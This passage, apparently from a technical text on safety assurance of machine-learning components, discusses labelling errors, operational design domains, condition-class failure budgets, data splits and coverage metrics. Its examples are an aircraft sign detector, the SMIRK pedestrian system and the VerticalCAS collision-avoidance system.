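Labelling errors can make a network look worse or better than it is. If 2 per cent of the images labelled "sign" contain none, a network that correctly reports no sign in them is marked as missing a sign each time. A true miss rate of 10 per cent then appears as 11.8 per cent, and a good network fails. The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the annotators overlook 3 per cent of the signs, all of them faint ones that the network also misses. The images are labelled "no sign", so they are left out of the miss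 rate. A network that misses 12.4 per cent of signs then appears to miss 9.7 per cent and meets the requirement.

When results are counted by encounter, a label error rate of one in 5,000 equals the limit. Testers can re-examine every apparent failure because there will be few, but this corrects only the label errors that count against the component. To find signs that both the annotators and the network missed, testers need a source independent of the images, such as a surveyed map of the airport's signs combined with the aircraft's recorded position.

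## How are training and test data tied to particular hazards and conditions?

A test of 15,000 encounters provides no evidence about kinds of encounter it doesn't include. Engineers therefore need to specify the conditions the data must contain, as well as the number of samples. They derive these conditions from the hazard analysis and record which hazard each picture relates to.

### From a hazard to a labelled picture

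A hazard is usually too broad to collect data for. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) discusses a driverless regional train whose neural network must detect obstacles on the track. An obstacle could be a fallen tree or a person in dark clothes, so a data requirement has to specify the kinds of obstacle, and the distances and lighting conditions at which the train must detect them.

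In the aircraft braking system, the component can cause a missing warning by failing to confirm a sign. Engineers ask in which conditions this is likely and may find, for example, that wet ground at dusk reflects the airport's lights. They turn this into a condition class with measurable limits, such as a wet surface and a sun less than 6 degrees below the horizon. A data requirement then states how many encounters of this class each data set must contain, and from how many airports. An invented record for one test encounter might look like this:

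| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Warning stays silent near a restricted area |
| Limit | 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per encounter, over all conditions |
| Condition class | Wet surface, sun 0 to 6 degrees below the horizon |
| Data requirement | At least 1,350 test encounters, from at least 20 airports |
| Origin | Airport, sign, date, aircraft and camera |
| Labels | Outline and distance of the sign in each picture, names of annotator and checker |
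| Data set | Test set, version 3; no training pictures from this airport |
| Result | Network version, and which of the 12 pictures it got right |

Engineers can use the record in both directions. If the hazard analysis changes, they can find the data requirements and pictures it affects. If they discover a wrong label, they can find every claim that depends on it.

Written data requirements are especially important for neural networks because training examples replace much of the specification. Banks and Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argue that training data capture the requirements a trained algorithm should satisfy. Salay and Czarnecki, however, argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. Data requirements partly address this problem because an auditor can at least check whether the images match them.

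The most widely used method for building this chain is probably AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a car that has to detect stop signs on British roads. The component must detect a sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 m. They list six features that could make detection harder, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign, and divide each into three or four levels. This gives 1,728 combinations, and one data requirement is to include examples of every combination that can occur. The team marks the levels for each picture in a table, finds too few pictures with heavy rain, and adds synthetic ones. AMLAS also requires a log of how the team collected, processed and altered the data, and why.

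### Data inside and outside the domain

A condition class covers part of the ODD, but some data fall outside the ODD or only appear to fall inside it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts data into categories to distinguish these cases. Its example is a network used during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet.

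| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | A combination of limits that cannot occur in use | Standing still at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
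| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.5 at 10,000 feet |
| Inlier | Wrong data that fall inside the ODD by mistake | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Data that only seem to be inside, because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

The network has to behave correctly on edge cases and feasible corner cases as well as on nominal data. A random sample will contain few edge or corner cases, so testers have to add them deliberately. Training data must exclude outliers, inliers and novelties.

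An outlier can also reveal a mistake in the ODD. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the designers must either exclude these aircraft or extend the ODD and collect more data. A shortage of data can instead lead them to narrow the ODD. The component in the example has to work down to 1,300 feet below sea level, but there were too few take-offs from such low airports to train on. The designers therefore restrict the network to sea level and above, and another part of the system has to handle lower altitudes.

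Novelties are the hardest category to deal with. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a system may be unable to detect them in service, because if it could, the missing parameter would already be part of the ODD. If the ODD specifies light, weather, speed and distance but not the make of sign, the unusual make of sign that a network never recognises is a novelty. Nobody can then define a condition class for it, and every picture of it counts as nominal.

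### Checking a public data set against the requirements

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) wrote data requirements for a car that must stop at British pedestrian crossings in daylight. The car has to identify pedestrians from 50 m away, the distance at which it must decide whether to stop. The team then checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against 14 requirements.

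The resolution and position of JAAD's cameras were suitable, but the dataset was unsuitable in many other ways. It contained no pelican crossings (a British type with traffic lights), no people with umbrellas and no fog. Its videos came from five locations, the vast majority from one. Pedestrians were much closer than 50 m in most pictures. There was also no information on whether anyone had checked the labels.

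A detector trained on JAAD missed 47 per cent of unobstructed pedestrians who were 50 to 75 pixels tall, compared with 7 per cent of those 200 to 400 pixels tall, averaged over a range of detection thresholds. Distant pedestrians look small, so the detector was weakest at the distances that matter most for stopping, and the data lacked those distances.

In pictures labelled as snowy, the miss rate for the same small pedestrians was only 39 per cent, but the snow was on the ground and none was falling. A team that defined a condition class simply as "snow" could have taken this rate as evidence that the detector works in a snowstorm.

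### A safety case with its own data

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* adapts these requirements to a simulated pedestrian braking system and generates data to match. It keeps the ODD very narrow to make a complete safety case feasible. The car drives on a country road by day in clear weather, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

One chain of requirements in this safety case starts with the hazard of a missed pedestrian. The component must identify any pedestrian whom the car would hit within 4 seconds, whatever the person's size. The images must therefore show all types of pedestrian in the operational design domain (ODD), at distances from 10 to 100 m. The developers then wrote scripts in which eight simulated pedestrians cross the road from either side, at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, or walk along it. Each pedestrian appears in 616 scenarios, making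 4,928 in all. The simulator labels every pixel, which removes annotators' errors.

The link between the data and the hazard is weaker for ghost braking. The safety case gives an animal or a traffic cone as examples of objects that might trigger it, but the data represent such objects only with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, in 100 scenarios. About 97 per cent of the test pictures show a pedestrian. The developers acknowledge that their negative examples have very little diversity, since nothing appears in the simulator unless someone adds it.

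One limit also changed between the specification and the test. The specification allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of all runs of five pictures, but the test results use a limit of 3 per cent. The component had two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of runs, so it passed only under the looser limit. Recording the original limit alongside the result would have exposed the difference.

The component consists of a detection network and an anomaly check. To prevent ghost braking, the check rejects pictures that look unlike the training data. Engineers from a company not involved in developing the network tested it on three previously unseen figures. The percentages below are shares of the pictures that show a pedestrian.

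| Pedestrians in the verification data | Pictures | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All within 50 m | 87,012 | 165 (0.2%) | 2,927 (3.4%) |
| Partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |
| Businesswoman, all distances | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker, all distances | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child, all distances | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

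The specification allows a miss rate of 7 per cent for pedestrians within 50 m, and the component easily meets this limit on average. But the network alone misses 16 per cent of pedestrians who are entering or leaving the picture. These pictures make up only about 1 per cent of those showing pedestrians within 50 m, so they hardly affect the average.

The anomaly check adds 2,546 misses of the construction worker and only 13 of the businesswoman, all within 50 m. Since each figure follows the same scripts, about a third of the 87,012 close pictures should show the worker. The component misses the worker in about 9 per cent of those, which is above the limit. The safety case includes a separate check of this limit for children, which the component passes, but not for the worker.

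The likely cause is that the anomaly check was trained on only three figures: a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business casual clothes. It may have classified a worker's clothes as anomalous. The developers' test did not reveal the problem because it used two other adults in everyday clothes, and the anomaly check added only 21 misses in that test.

Trials of the whole system did not reveal the problem either. The car braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, although it hit two pedestrians who were very close. Even 25 independent successes support only the claim that the system's rate of failing to brake is below 11 per cent.

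### An average that passes while the system fails

In the aircraft braking system, a weakness in one class can be much more harmful. Suppose the network misses half the images in 1 per cent of encounters and 5 per cent of the images in the rest. The average miss rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0545, well below the required maximum of 0.1.

With a miss rate of 0.5, the component fails in 39 per cent of encounters in the difficult class, even if the images within an encounter are independent. This class therefore causes about 3.9 failures in every 1,000 encounters overall, which is 19 times the objective. All other encounters add about one failure in every two million encounters.

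If developers reduced the miss rate in the difficult class from 0.5 to 0.25, the component would fail in 1.4 per cent of those encounters, and the system would meet its objective. The average miss rate would fall only from 0.0545 to 0.052, so a team that watched only the average could easily dismiss the improvement.

### A failure budget for each class

The remedy is to apply the objective to the sum over all condition classes:

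$$\sum_c w_c\,q_c \le 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

Here *w*<sub>*c*</sub> is the share of encounters that belong to class *c*, and *q*<sub>*c*</sub> is the probability that the component fails in an encounter of that class. The classes must not overlap and must together cover the whole ODD. Designers give each class part of the objective, much as Salay and colleagues divided their crash limit among driving situations. Dividing a class's part by its share of encounters gives the failure rate allowed within the class.

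The table below shows one possible division, with invented shares. The number of test encounters follows from the rule of three.

| Condition class | Share of encounters | Part of the objective | Failure rate allowed in the class | Failure-free encounters needed | Encounters needed to find them by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 12 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 7,500 | 22,500 | 25,000 |
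| Dry dusk | 9% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 1,800 | 5,400 | 60,000 |
| Wet dusk | 0.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 450 | 1,350 | 150,000 |
| Strong glare | 0.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 | 300 | 300,000 |

The component is allowed to fail in 1 of every 100 encounters with strong glare because the aircraft meets such glare only once in 1,000 encounters. Testing this class requires 300 failure-free encounters with glare. The team would need about 300,000 encounters in total to meet that many by chance, so the approach saves effort only if the team can seek out glare, for instance by taxiing towards a low sun.

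The four tests together need 29,550 encounters, about twice the 15,000 that a single test of the overall objective requires. Four separate bounds at 95 per cent confidence guarantee only 80 per cent confidence that all four hold. Raising that overall confidence to 95 per cent would take nearly 50 per cent more encounters.

This extra work gives the team a result it can transfer to other places. A random sample of 15,000 encounters would include about 15 with strong glare. If none of those produced a failure, the testers could claim only that the failure rate in glare is below 18 per cent. At an airport where glare is ten times as common, a rate just below 18 per cent would by itself cause nearly nine times as many failures as the objective allows. After 300 failure-free encounters in glare, the bound on glare's contribution to the failure rate at that airport would be half the objective.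 The designers could then recalculate the sum with the new airport's shares instead of repeating the whole test.

The calculation is accurate only if the shares are. If glare occurs in 3 of every 1,000 encounters instead of the assumed 1, a component that just meets its limit for the class causes three times as many failures as the budget allows. Testing on more pictures of glare can't correct this. The shares have to come from other sources, such as weather records, airport surveys and logs of where aircraft taxi.

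### Why training and test data need different proportions

Salay and Czarnecki note that even a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases, because these are often rarer than others. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all examples, so a class with 1 per cent of the pictures has little influence. Developers can collect more pictures of this class, repeat the ones they have or, as Lyssenko and colleagues did for critical pedestrians, raise the penalty for errors on them. The training set's proportions do not have to match those in service, because developers do not use it to estimate a failure rate.

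The developers of SMIRK based the mix of pedestrians in their data partly on risk. Adult men account for 39 per cent of Sweden's population but 57 per cent of pedestrians killed in collisions with vehicles, and they make up half of the SMIRK data. Children make up 12.5 per cent of the data, close to the 12 per cent of those killed who were under 20. These proportions are for the full data, but the training set contained no children, so a data requirement should state which data set it applies to.

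Changing the proportions can make a network's scores misleading. Suppose half the training pictures contain a sign, but only 1 in 100 pictures do in use. If a score of 0.98 is the correct probability that a sign is present in the training data, the same score corresponds to a probability of only about one in three in use. Developers have to correct the scores or set the detection threshold on data with realistic proportions. Otherwise, training that reduces missed signs may cause many more false alarms.

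Test sets can contain extra examples of dangerous classes too. Paterson and colleagues expect the final verification data to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause problems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Testers then have to weight the results by how often each class occurs in use. In the example with the difficult class, a test with 1,000 encounters from that class and 1,000 others would show failures in about 19 per cent of encounters. Weighting the two groups by 0.01 and 0.99 gives the correct rate of 0.39 per cent.

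Weighting corrects the proportions between classes, but not a biased choice of examples within a class. If testers pick only the worst pictures of wet dusk, they will overestimate the failure rate for the whole class. They should choose encounters at random within each class or make the worst cases a separate class with its own share.

### Splitting the data by place and day

If a team assigned single pictures to training and testing at random, many test pictures would have near-copies from the same encounter in the training set. Keeping whole encounters together prevents this, but the aircraft may pass the same sign again the next day, and the network could have learned that sign's scratches and the building behind it. Even if each sign is kept in one set, signs in the two sets can come from the same airport, with the same lamps and paint. To claim that the component works at new airports,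 the designers have to test it at airports that do not appear in the training data.

Training and test data should also come from different days, because pictures from one wet evening share the same clouds and puddles, and perhaps the same dirt on the lens. But separating the data by both place and day leaves some of it unusable. Suppose a team has equal amounts of data from ten airports on the same 100 days, and reserves two airports and 20 days for testing. Only 4 per cent of the data come from a reserved airport on a reserved day, and 64 per cent are available for training. The remaining 32 per cent come from a reserved airport on an unreserved day, or the reverse, so the team can't use them for either purpose.

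In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the developers keep frames from the same video together when they divide their data into training and validation sets. They also use different figures for development, internal testing and final verification, because pictures of the same figure are so similar. Using separate figures allowed the verification data to reveal the problem with the construction worker. However, the scenery hardly varies between the sets, so the results don't show how the system would perform on roads that look different.

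It may be impossible to split a dataset strictly by location if it covers only a few places. JAAD has five locations, and reserving the main one for testing would remove most of the training data. Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that they cannot assess how their detector would perform elsewhere without collecting and labelling more data.

### Deriving the domain from data

So far, experts have defined the ODD first and collected data to match. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reverse the order for systems whose conditions are too complex to write down in advance. They represent each recorded condition as a point, with one coordinate for each parameter, such as speed or altitude. Each point *i* gives any new condition *x* an affinity α<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*), which is 1 at the point itself and falls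 towards 0 with distance. The method combines them as

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

For example, two points with affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 give a total of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if its total affinity reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold by conformal prediction so that the method wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of valid conditions. If they know a condition lies outside the ODD, they shrink the influence of nearby points until the condition's total affinity is low enough to exclude it.

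They tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODDs they knew. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions that the method placed inside the ODD were actually inside it. However, with a threshold meant to exclude 10 per cent of valid conditions, it recognised only 59 per cent of the true ODD for vertical manoeuvres and 46 per cent for horizontal ones. The 10 per cent figure applies to conditions like those in the recordings, and the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either ODD.

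An ODD that is too small is the safer error, since the system can refuse to operate outside it. The method also largely excludes gaps in the data from the ODD. In one experiment, the researchers removed a region from the vertical ODD and tested points inside it. The smallest convex shape around the remaining data wrongly included 55 per cent of these points, while the method wrongly included 4 per cent, or 0.6 per cent once it had examples of excluded conditions.

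Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the ODD their method produces reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It includes dangerous conditions that occur in the recordings and excludes valid ones that don't. The method also merges repeated observations of the same condition before it draws the boundary, so the ODD does not include each condition's share of the data, which a failure budget needs. The method does keep the counts separately.

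It would be circular to define the ODD from the same data used to show that the ODD is covered, because any condition missing from the recordings would fall outside the ODD by definition. For example, if no aircraft in the recordings taxied past a sign at dusk in wet conditions, the data requirements would omit that combination, even though nobody had decided that the system doesn't need to handle it. Engineers can avoid this by comparing the derived ODD with the condition classes from the hazard analysis. For any class outside the ODD, they must either collect data or forbid operation in those conditions.

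## How can one show that the data cover the operating conditions?

After defining its condition classes and collecting data for them, a team still has to check that the data cover the ODD. Data are complete if they contain all relevant conditions and combinations, however rare. They are representative if those conditions occur about as often in the data as in use.

One data set can rarely serve both to estimate the overall failure rate and to test performance in rare conditions. A representative set contains too few encounters with strong glare to test the system properly in that condition. A set with enough of them gives a misleading overall failure rate unless the testers weight the results, which requires knowing what the data contain and how often each condition occurs in operation.

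### What EASA's objectives leave open

Four objectives in EASA's concept paper deal with coverage. Their numbers and wording here come from Issue 02 and may change when EASA finalises Issue 03.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | Write down requirements for all data, including completeness, representativeness and independence of the data sets | How complete or representative the data must be |
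| DM-07 | Verify the data against these requirements | Which method to use, and which result is good enough |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate, and that the test data cover the whole ODD | What the "necessary level" of completeness and representativeness is |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the trained network is complete, including its performance for all pairs of ODD parameters | How finely to divide each parameter, and how many tests each pair needs |

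To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the data points in each. It also suggests using principal component analysis to plot data with many parameters in two dimensions. The points should fill the plot evenly, and the team should thin out clusters or add data to empty areas. A representative sample of taxiing would fail this check, because nine tenths of its points would come from clear daylight and form a dense cluster.

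The same tension appears in EASA's account of representativeness, under which data should be sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)". Uniform sampling gives the right distribution only if all conditions are equally common. EASA also wants both properties considered in each of the three data sets, although developers often have good reason to over-represent rare conditions in the training set.

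### Pairwise coverage

Suppose a team describes the sign detector's ODD by ten parameters, such as light, wetness, speed and the condition of the paint, and divides each into five ranges. That makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, far too many to test. Pairwise coverage requires only that each range of one parameter occur at least once with each range of every other parameter. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of ranges, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each encounter has a value for all ten parameters and therefore covers 45 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen encounters are enough to cover them all.

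The method comes from software testing, where many faults depend on only one or two settings. A neural network, however, may fail only when three conditions occur together. For example, it might miss signs only when the paint is faded, the ground is wet and the sun is low. There are 15,000 such three-way combinations, and 50 encounters can cover at most 6,000 of them, so a 50-encounter test that covers every pair would still leave at least 60 per cent untried.

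Covering a combination of conditions once also gives very little evidence about the failure rate. After one successful test, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the component fails less than 95 per cent of the time in those conditions.

The result also depends on how the team divides the parameters. Dividing each parameter into two ranges gives 180 combinations to cover, while ten ranges give 4,500. A team could reach full coverage just by using coarser ranges, and LM-16 does not rule this out.

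### Covering every combination that matters

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) requires the data to contain every combination of ranges except those that are impossible or harmless, which is a stricter standard than covering pairs. The team, from the German Aerospace Center, first merges related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. It then works out how the remaining parameters depend on one another, uses this to exclude combinations, and divides what is left into bins, with finer bins for more critical parameters.

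They tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system in which neural networks advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). Its five inputs are the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time to their closest approach and the previous advice. The bins chosen for these inputs give 55,296,000 combinations. They then reduced the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advice to one bin each, which left 192,000 combinations.

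Mechanics allowed further exclusions. A collision is possible only if the aircraft can close the vertical gap in the time left. With a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute and a level intruder, the largest relevant difference in altitude, in feet, is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau)$$

where τ is the time to closest approach in seconds, 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near collision, and 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD. Ten seconds before closest approach, for example, only differences up to about 630 feet matter. The team also excluded encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations.

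The team's 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered only 2,001 of the combinations that remained after the exclusions, or 2.62 per cent. Before the exclusions, they covered 6,455 of 192,000, or 3.36 per cent. This low coverage is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations to cover every combination. The list of 74,415 missing combinations is useful because engineers can turn them into new simulations.

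Two of the reductions are questionable. Aircraft moving apart are safe only if they continue to do so. If the pilot's aircraft is 500 feet below the intruder and descending, and the network wrongly advises a climb 30 seconds before closest approach, the aircraft may reach the intruder's altitude just in time to collide. A test should look for this kind of error. The intruder's vertical speed has only one bin because the intruder always flew level in the simulations. Covering all 76,416 combinations would therefore leave climbing and descending intruders untested, although the original ODD includes them.

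Stefani and colleagues stress that a covered bin shows only that someone tested there, not that the network behaved correctly. Their method is also limited to parameters whose values have an order, such as altitude, so it could not yet handle the make of a sign. Fewer combinations could be safely excluded for sign detection, because no equation gives the combinations of puddles and low sun that cannot mislead a camera.

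### Hulls, spheres and densities

The number of bins grows so fast with the number of parameters that some engineers measure coverage as a volume instead. Stefani and colleagues summarise Hirschle and colleagues' 2024 comparison of such measures.

Coverage can be measured as the share of the ODD's volume that lies inside the convex hull of the data, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all of them. This measure does not account for gaps inside the hull. With ten parameters, for example, one sample at each of the 1,024 combinations of extreme values gives a coverage of 100 per cent, even if the data contain no ordinary conditions. The hull also takes very long to compute when there are many parameters.

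A second measure puts a sphere around each sample and adds up the volumes. Overlapping regions count more than once, so coverage can exceed 100 per cent. The result also depends heavily on the radius, which has no obvious right value. With ten parameters, increasing the radius by 10 per cent multiplies each sphere's volume by 2.6.

Kernel density estimation replaces each sample with a smooth hump and adds the humps together, so the sum is low where data are scarce. Hirschle and colleagues found that a measure based on it worked better with many parameters and could locate poorly covered regions. The engineer has to choose the width of the humps. If they are too wide, they hide real gaps, and if they are too narrow, every space between samples looks like a gap. All three measures also require the engineer to put different parameters on a common scale, for example by deciding how many knots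 of taxiing speed count as much as one degree of the sun's elevation.

### Comparing the data with a target distribution

Volumes and bin counts show where data exist but not whether the proportions are right. To check the proportions, engineers need a target distribution of how often each value should occur. A companion study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), recommends taking this distribution from, in order of preference, operational data, simulations, physical reasoning or expert opinion.

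EASA names the chi-squared test as one way to compare data with a target distribution. For each bin, the tester squares the difference between the observed and the expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. If the sum, χ², is larger than chance would usually produce, the data fail the test.

The χ² test works badly for large data sets. Suppose 10 per cent of pictures should show a wet surface and 10.5 per cent do. With 1,000 pictures, χ² is 0.28, well below the limit of 3.84. With a million pictures it is 278, and the data fail because of a difference that hardly matters. Stefani and colleagues had nearly two million rows for each of two collision-avoidance systems, and the test rejected even a parameter whose values were meant to be uniform and were almost perfectly so. With 100 bins and that much data, deviations of about 1 per cent per bin are enough for rejection.

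The rejections probably also occurred because the test assumes independent samples, while the rows are successive moments of simulated flights, so neighbouring rows are nearly identical. Counting each flight as one sample would have made the test much less strict.

Stefani and colleagues replaced the test with two measures of how large the difference is. If *P*(*x*) is the target share of bin *x* and *Q*(*x*) its share of the data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Cramér's V are

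$$D = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\sum_x \frac{(Q(x)-P(x))^2}{P(x)}}$$

where *n* is the number of samples. Both are 0 for a perfect match. A V of 0.1 means that bins are typically about 10 per cent fuller or emptier than they should be, whatever the size of the data set. An empty bin would make *D* infinite, so the team gives each empty bin a share of one in a million.

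EASA sets no limits for either measure. The team therefore proposes its own:

| Rating | *D* | *V* | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.1 | Strong evidence of representativeness |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Generally acceptable with a rationale |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.2 to 0.3 | Mitigation or targeted sampling recommended |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Weaker argument for coverage |
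| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.4 or more | Claim of representativeness at risk |

The team required at least one sample in every bin before applying these ratings. Four of the eight parameters met this condition and rated "Excellent" on both measures. The other four failed on *D* and got mixed ratings on *V*.

| Parameter | Bins with data | *D* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002, Excellent | 0.0013, Excellent |
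| Distance to intruder | 100% | 0.0236, Excellent | 0.0212, Excellent |
| Relative altitude | 90% | 1.04, Fail | 0.168, Good |
| Own vertical speed | 64% | 1.55, Fail | 0.236, Moderate |
| Relative heading | 95% | 1.16, Fail | 0.556, Fail |

The altitude data had samples in nine out of ten bins but were concentrated within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target distribution was a broad bell curve. Data can therefore cover most bins without having the right proportions. The altitude data may still be realistic, because the target was an expert's assumption, and Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters tend to occur at small differences in altitude. The excellent result for time to closest approach is less impressive than it looks, because recording at a fixed rate while the time counts down produces uniform data almost automatically.

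The published values of *V* do not match the printed formula. For small deviations, *V*² is about twice *D*, so a *D* of 0.0236 for the distance to the intruder implies a *V* of about 0.22, which would be "Moderate". The published value is one tenth of that. The published values were probably also divided by the degrees of freedom (the number of bins minus one), a step that appears in the study's discussion but not in its formula. Without that division, *V* for relative altitude would be about 1.7 instead of 0.168, and all four parameters that failed on *D* would also fail on *V*, removing the apparent disagreement between the measures.

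### A good rating without fog

The ratings have a more serious weakness. Suppose the target for a camera system is 90 per cent clear weather, 9 per cent rain and 1 per cent fog, but the data contain 95 per cent clear weather, 5 per cent rain and no fog.

| Weather | Target | Data | Contribution to *D* | Contribution to *V*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 95% | −0.049 | 0.003 |
| Rain | 9% | 5% | 0.053 | 0.018 |
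| Fog | 1% | 0% | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.096 | 0.031 |

A *D* of 0.096 is rated "Good", and so is the *V* of 0.17 (the square root of 0.031). If the sign detector failed in every encounter in fog, it would fail in 1 of every 100 encounters, which is 50 times its limit, but one could not detect this from these data.

The rating also depends on the share that the team assigns to an empty bin. With one in a thousand instead of one in a million, *D* would fall to 0.028, which is "Excellent". With one in a trillion, it would rise to 0.23, which is "Moderate".

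The rule that every bin must contain a sample would reject this data set, but the rule is easy to satisfy. If a million pictures include one of fog, every bin has a sample, both measures are still "Good", and the data would pass the whole procedure. The ratings can be even higher for rarer conditions. If strong glare makes up 0.1 per cent of use but only one picture in a million, and all other proportions are correct, both measures are "Excellent".

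This happens because both measures give rare conditions little weight, however dangerous they are. Stefani and colleagues plan to set tighter limits for parameters that matter more for safety and to require enough samples in each bin for a reliable estimate. The minimum sample count matters more than the tighter limits, and one way to derive it is from a failure budget for each condition class.

Checking one parameter at a time also fails to detect missing combinations. Suppose 10 per cent of pictures in use show a wet surface, 10 per cent are taken at dusk, and 1 per cent show both. Data with the right share of wet pictures and the right share of dusk pictures get a perfect score of 0 on both parameters even if no picture shows a wet surface at dusk. The team looks for such gaps in its completeness check, which comes second because adding data to correct the proportions also changes which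 combinations are present. Adding data for 74,000 missing combinations would in turn upset the proportions, so a team may have to keep separate data sets or weight its results.

### Earlier European trials

ForMuLA, a 2023 project by EASA and Collins Aerospace on a network that predicts the remaining useful life of equipment, had already encountered problems with the chi-squared test. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project used chi-squared and three similar tests to compare the durations of flight phases with bell-shaped target distributions. It reported that data could fail even when they visibly matched the target, and that changing the significance level could change the result. Small or empty bins also made the test unreliable. To assess completeness, ForMuLA divided the ODD into combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and engineers judged by eye whether each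 contained enough examples.

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a two-year study for EASA by Airbus Protect and two other organisations, reached a similar conclusion in a broader trial. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, then tested a range of methods on toy data, larger data sets and aviation tasks, including collision avoidance and the detection of damage in pictures of aircraft. Ideally, a method would isolate each factor separately, but none of those tested isolated even a few. The results were still encouraging for numerical data and pictures, but not helpful for recorded speech.

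The MLEAP Consortium concludes that no single tool is enough and that experts have to interpret the results. It recommends specifying the data from the ODD, then using the trained network's behaviour to find weaknesses in the data. For example, if the sign detector often misses signs with worn paint, the team might collect more pictures of them. The team has to look for these weaknesses using validation data, not test data.

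### Probabilistic models of the ODD

A more direct way to get the proportions right is to model them before collecting the data. Wiesbrock does this for driverless trains. The model starts from an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur in the ODD, their properties and their relations. For example, a track consists of segments with a length and a curvature, and signals have a type, a state and a position. The model adds the probability of each combination.

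Writing down all these probabilities by hand would be impossible, so the modeller states how often each property occurs overall and describes the dependencies between properties as functions. For example, a function can express that summers are warmer than winters or that high-speed lines have no tight curves. Software then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can draw test cases at random from the model or use its probabilities to weight results they already have.

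Without such weights, the mix of test cases distorts the result. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs scores 94 per cent on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but only 90.7 per cent when the test has the same proportions of cats and dogs as Germany. Pairwise testing distorts the result too, because it includes each kind of animal about equally often. In Wiesbrock's earlier experiments, even rough statistical models gave significantly better estimates than combinatorial selection.

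The model's accuracy depends on how well it represents the dependencies between conditions, which matter most for rare combinations. If 10 per cent of encounters happen in wet conditions and 10 per cent happen at dusk, anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent could happen in both. The modeller cannot narrow this range from the overall shares alone and so needs joint records, such as weather reports matched with the times when aircraft taxi.

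Test cases drawn at random from a model of the operating conditions will rarely include rare hazards, even if the model is correct. For these hazards, the model is more useful for weighting test cases that testers include deliberately.

### Neuron coverage

Some researchers have looked for gaps in test coverage inside the network instead of in the ODD. In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The idea came from ordinary software testing, where a line of code that no test has executed may contain an undetected fault. Others refined the measure, for example by recording how strongly each neuron responds.

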